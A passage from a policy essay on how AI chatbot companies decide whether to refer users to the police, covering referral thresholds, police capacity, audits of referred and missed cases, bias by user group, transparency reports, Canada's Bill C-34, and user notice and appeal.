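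OpenAI will apply one of the October measures to all users. According to Constantin, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will not reconstruct how an attacker obtained his weapons. Such a rule doesn't require flagging anyone, so it can't single out a harmless person as a suspect. But it restricts every historian and journalist who asks, so it is justified only if the harm to each of them is tiny.

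### What reviewers and the police can handle

The formula does not account for limits on police time. Diab warns that a duty to report would leave police to gather the missing context for many ambiguous cases.

Suppose a company refers 200 people to the police, four of whom are future attackers, and the police have a 20% chance of stopping each attack. On average, they prevent 0.8 attacks. The company then lowers its threshold and refers 1,000 people, including eight future attackers. If the same officers now have a fifth as much time for each case, and their chance of success falls in proportion, they prevent only 0.32 attacks on average, even though the company has referred twice as many attackers.

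If police spend less time on each referral, their success may not fall proportionally, since a quick check for a gun licence could identify some of the most dangerous people. Still, a company should agree with the police on roughly how many cases they can investigate, and rank its referrals so the police know which to look at first. If several companies report to the same force, they need a common scale for ranking referrals, or the company that uses the most alarming language will get the most attention.

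A shortage of reviewers justifies a high threshold less well than a shortage of police officers does, because an AI company can hire more people to read flagged chats. If it raises the threshold because the review queue is too long, it is accepting missed cases to save money, and it should have to disclose that.

An independent body could sort reports before they reach the police. Diab describes a proposal for a commission staffed by threat-assessment professionals, similar to the Canadian agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides which to forward. He agrees that it could reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable. But he objects that companies would still have to scan millions of private chats, and that the commission would still have to judge fragments of conversations.

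Scanning already happens, so that part of the objection is stronger against a new legal duty than against a body that sorts voluntary referrals. The second part depends on what other information the commission could see. With access to police and gun-licence records, it could judge cases much better than a company can, but it would also be a government agency that combines people's private chats with their official files. It would need strict limits on how long it kept the files of people it cleared.

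### Auditing the cases a company referred

Somebody has to check whether a company keeps to the referral threshold it chooses, and the most obvious source of evidence is the police. For each referral, they could return a short form recording whether they found a credible plan, a weapon or another danger, and whether they already knew the person. The company and the police should define "credible plan" beforehand, so that neither can widen the definition after seeing the results.

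Suppose the police confirm a credible plan in 20 of 200 referrals. The observed share is 10%, and the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share is roughly 7% to 15%. If the next 200 referrals include 30 confirmed plans, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

If 10% of the people referred have credible plans, and one planner in 100 attacks, then about 0.1% of the people referred would have attacked. That is a fifth of the 0.5% threshold, so with the starting values these referrals would do more harm than good unless they also prevented enough violence of other kinds.

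Missing answers can matter much more than sample size. If the police report back on only 120 of the 200 cases and confirm 20 plans, the true number could be anywhere from 20 to 100, depending on what they found in the other 80. A company could make its record look better by publishing only the 120 cases. An honest report would also list the other 80 as "unknown".

Police forms also can't record what the user would have done if no one had intervened. An officer who finds no weapon may have arrived a week before the user bought one. Asking the police again after six months or a year would help, though it means keeping a suspect's file open for longer.

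A blind second review checks the company's own judgement. A second reviewer reads the same material without knowing the first one's decision or the outcome, and auditors count how often the two agree. A high agreement rate can be misleading because both reviewers will dismiss most cases. If each refers 10% of cases at random, they will still agree 82% of the time, so 85% agreement would be a poor result.

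Auditors can add old cases, with names removed, to the review queue and see whether reviewers who don't know the outcome would refer them. They can also change one detail of a case and send the new version to different reviewers. If reviewers refer a threat against their own chief executive but dismiss the same threat against a sheriff, they are protecting their company better than the public. Blind review would also show whether managers overrule reviewers, if the file records each person's recommendation separately.

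### Looking for the cases a company missed

Missed cases are much harder to audit, because nobody has marked them. If auditors review *n* randomly chosen users and find no attacker, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, because at that rate a sample of *n* would contain no attackers about 5% of the time.

To show that fewer than one unflagged user in 12 million is a future attacker, auditors would therefore have to review 36 million of these users and find no attackers. At 3,300 reviews a day, that would take about 30 years. They would also have to follow those users over time, since reading the chats can't show who will attack.

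It is more feasible to look for credible plans, and to look where they are most likely to be. The table uses the numbers from the earlier screening example and covers the case where auditors find no credible plan in any sample.

| Group | People in the group | People reviewed | Credible plans the company could still have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated but not referred | About 12,000 | 600 | Up to 60 |
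| Flagged, then dismissed by an employee | About 1.2 million | 3,000 | Up to 1,200 |
| Never flagged | About 1.2 billion | 30,000 | Up to 120,000 |

The sample of cases just below the threshold is the smallest but gives by far the most useful result, so a company should review many of these cases, a moderate number of dismissed flags, and only a few unflagged users. Random checks on unflagged users also invade the privacy of people whom nobody suspects of anything, because employees or auditors would read their conversations. A company could limit these checks to users who have agreed to share their chats for research, though people with something to hide would probably refuse.

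The best way to find missed attackers is to start from attacks. After each one, the police could ask the main AI companies whether the attacker had an account, and each company could record where the case stopped: no flag, a dismissed flag, an investigation without a referral, or a referral. Suppose that over several years one company identifies 20 attackers who had accounts, four of whom it had referred. The sensitivity of its referral process would be 20%, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. That range is wide, but it would be far more informative than anything outsiders have now.

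According to Diab, Altman assured Solomon in March that OpenAI would review past cases under its new protocols to see whether it should report any of them. OpenAI should publish the number that now qualify, even if it is embarrassing, because it would show how much the looser criteria increase referrals.

### Error rates by group

Screening software can work well on average and still keep flagging the same kinds of harmless people, such as crime novelists or people who write in a second language. This is easy to measure for flags because nearly everybody in any large group is harmless, so the share of a group that the software flags is almost the same as the group's false alarm rate. If the software flags one English speaker in 1,000 and one Arabic speaker in 500, no plausible difference in the number of mass attackers could explain the gap.

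Such a comparison doesn't show why the rates differ. The software may mistranslate an idiom, or one group may have been discussing a war in the news. Auditors would have to read a sample of flags from both groups to find out.

There are too few referrals to use the same method. If 30 of 200 referrals concern people writing in a second language and the police confirm plans in two of those cases, the confirmation rate is 7%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 21%. A company would need years of referrals to detect any bias that isn't extreme. Until then, it can give reviewers pairs of invented cases that differ only in the writer's dialect, religion or mental health, and compare the reviewers' decisions.

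Privacy is also a problem, because a company often doesn't know a user's ethnicity or diagnosis, and most people would not want it to guess. Language, country and the subject of the conversation are less sensitive, so they are a better place to start.

### Public reports and outside auditors

OpenAI says its first Community Safety Report will appear in early 2027, cover the second half of 2026, and be updated every six months, so it should include the quarter in which the company made more than 200 referrals. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to any particular figures. It has also promised to share "meaningful findings", but it will decide what counts as meaningful. Its existing transparency reports are no substitute, because they cover only government requests.

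A useful report would give the number of people at each stage, from flags to referrals, and separate threats against one person from planned mass attacks. It would also list what the police found and note the cases in which they never replied. Including the number of users would let readers tell whether a rise in referrals came from growth or from a lower threshold. A company could publish all of this without revealing how its detectors work. For small countries, it might have to combine several years of data so that nobody could identify the person behind a single referral.

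Companies understandably fear publishing such figures. DLA Piper warns in *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) that the bill's digital safety plans could serve as a roadmap for regulators and class actions. A company that asks the police about every referral and reports that 90% were false alarms will also look worse than a competitor that never asked. The only fair solution is to require the same figures from every company. Canada could do this by regulation, although Geist, in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), criticises the government for already leaving dozens of key issues to regulation.

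After Tumbler Ridge, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy complained that no Canadian regulator had known about the companies' protocols or had the authority to examine their decisions. The bill would change part of this, because the Digital Safety Commission would see the circumstances of every notification to the police. The Commission could compare these with the RCMP's findings if the RCMP agreed to share them.

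It would also have to be willing to criticise both the companies and the government. The federal cabinet would appoint its three to five members, and OpenMedia, a Canadian digital-rights group, wants it to be more independent. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that the group told the heritage committee this in November and also asked for companies' safety plans to include protections for users' rights. For referrals, that could mean reporting how many harmless people a company's system had affected, as well as how many threats it found.

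Private auditors are another option, and the EU already requires very large online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with its platform law. But an auditor who wants to be hired again may be lenient with the company. An audit can also be worthless if it only confirms that staff followed the company's own rules, since the rules may be bad. Auditors should at least read the original chats under strict confidentiality, publish their main results without needing the company's permission, and choose the sample themselves, because finding no missed plan among the 600 cases means very little if the company selected them.

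### Notice and appeal

OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban but describes no appeal against a referral. A company can't take back what it has told the police, but an appeal could still lead to a correction. If a second team decided that the referral was a mistake, the company could tell the police in writing, so that the next officer who opens the file sees the correction next to the original report.

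People can't appeal a referral unless they know the company made it. Cheon and colleagues recommend notifying them later, except when notice would obstruct an investigation or increase the risk, in which case the company would have to record its reasons. They also mention a weaker model from US health privacy law, under which patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records. Such a list would cost the company less than notifying everyone, but it would help only people who already suspect they were referred.

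The main objection to notice is that it could tip off or provoke an attacker. Bill C-34, which is before the Parliament of Canada, addresses a version of this concern. When a social media company tells a user what it did about flagged content, the bill would forbid it to mention a police report. The chatbot rules contain no such ban, but they don't require notice either.

A reasonable compromise is to notify the user after six months unless the police request a delay, which they would have to renew periodically. If the police have already visited someone, a letter explaining which company reported him and why would reveal little and might be a relief. Notice would also improve the statistics, because harmless people could complain and auditors would learn of mistakes that neither the company nor the police had recognised.

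### Why companies may report too much

Under the formula, liability for missed cases could push a company strongly towards over-reporting. Suppose the company bears the full harm of an attack it failed to report but only 2% of the harm of a false alarm. Its threshold falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000. It may fall further, because a company that has called the police is largely safe from blame even if they fail to prevent the attack. For the company, *e* is then close to 1, and the threshold becomes 1 in 50,000. That is 250 times lower than the threshold that serves the public interest, and it gives the company an incentive to refer even cases that the police could do nothing about.

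Diab expects a legal duty to have this effect. According to the Epoch Times article, Bill C-34 is likely to have it even without such a duty. DLA Piper says each day of a continuing violation would count separately towards the bill's penalties, though these apply only to breaches of the bill's duties, which don't include calling the police.

The bill's complaints system also makes failures to act easier to report than needless interventions. Chatbot companies would have to give users a simple tool to report that a chatbot failed to respond to someone's violent intentions. The Parliament of Canada text requires no matching tool for users whose chats the company interrupted without good reason, though they could complain to a contact person at the company. The figures the regulator receives would probably include many failures to act and few needless interventions.

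One remedy is to protect a company from liability for a missed case if it followed a published threshold that outside auditors had checked. The bill's due diligence defence, which excuses a company that took proper care, could come to provide this protection against the bill's own penalties. The objection is that bereaved families would lose a way to hold a careless company to account. The protection should therefore not apply if a company ignored its own procedure, for instance if managers overruled the investigators without recording a reason.

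Another option is to make companies pay for false alarms. A fee for every referral would also discourage good referrals, especially from small companies. It would be safer to charge only companies whose referrals the police repeatedly find useless, and to let harmless people claim compensation if a company sent a report about them that no careful reviewer would have sent. Even a modest risk of paying compensation would give a company a reason to check whether a user is writing a novel before reporting them to the police.
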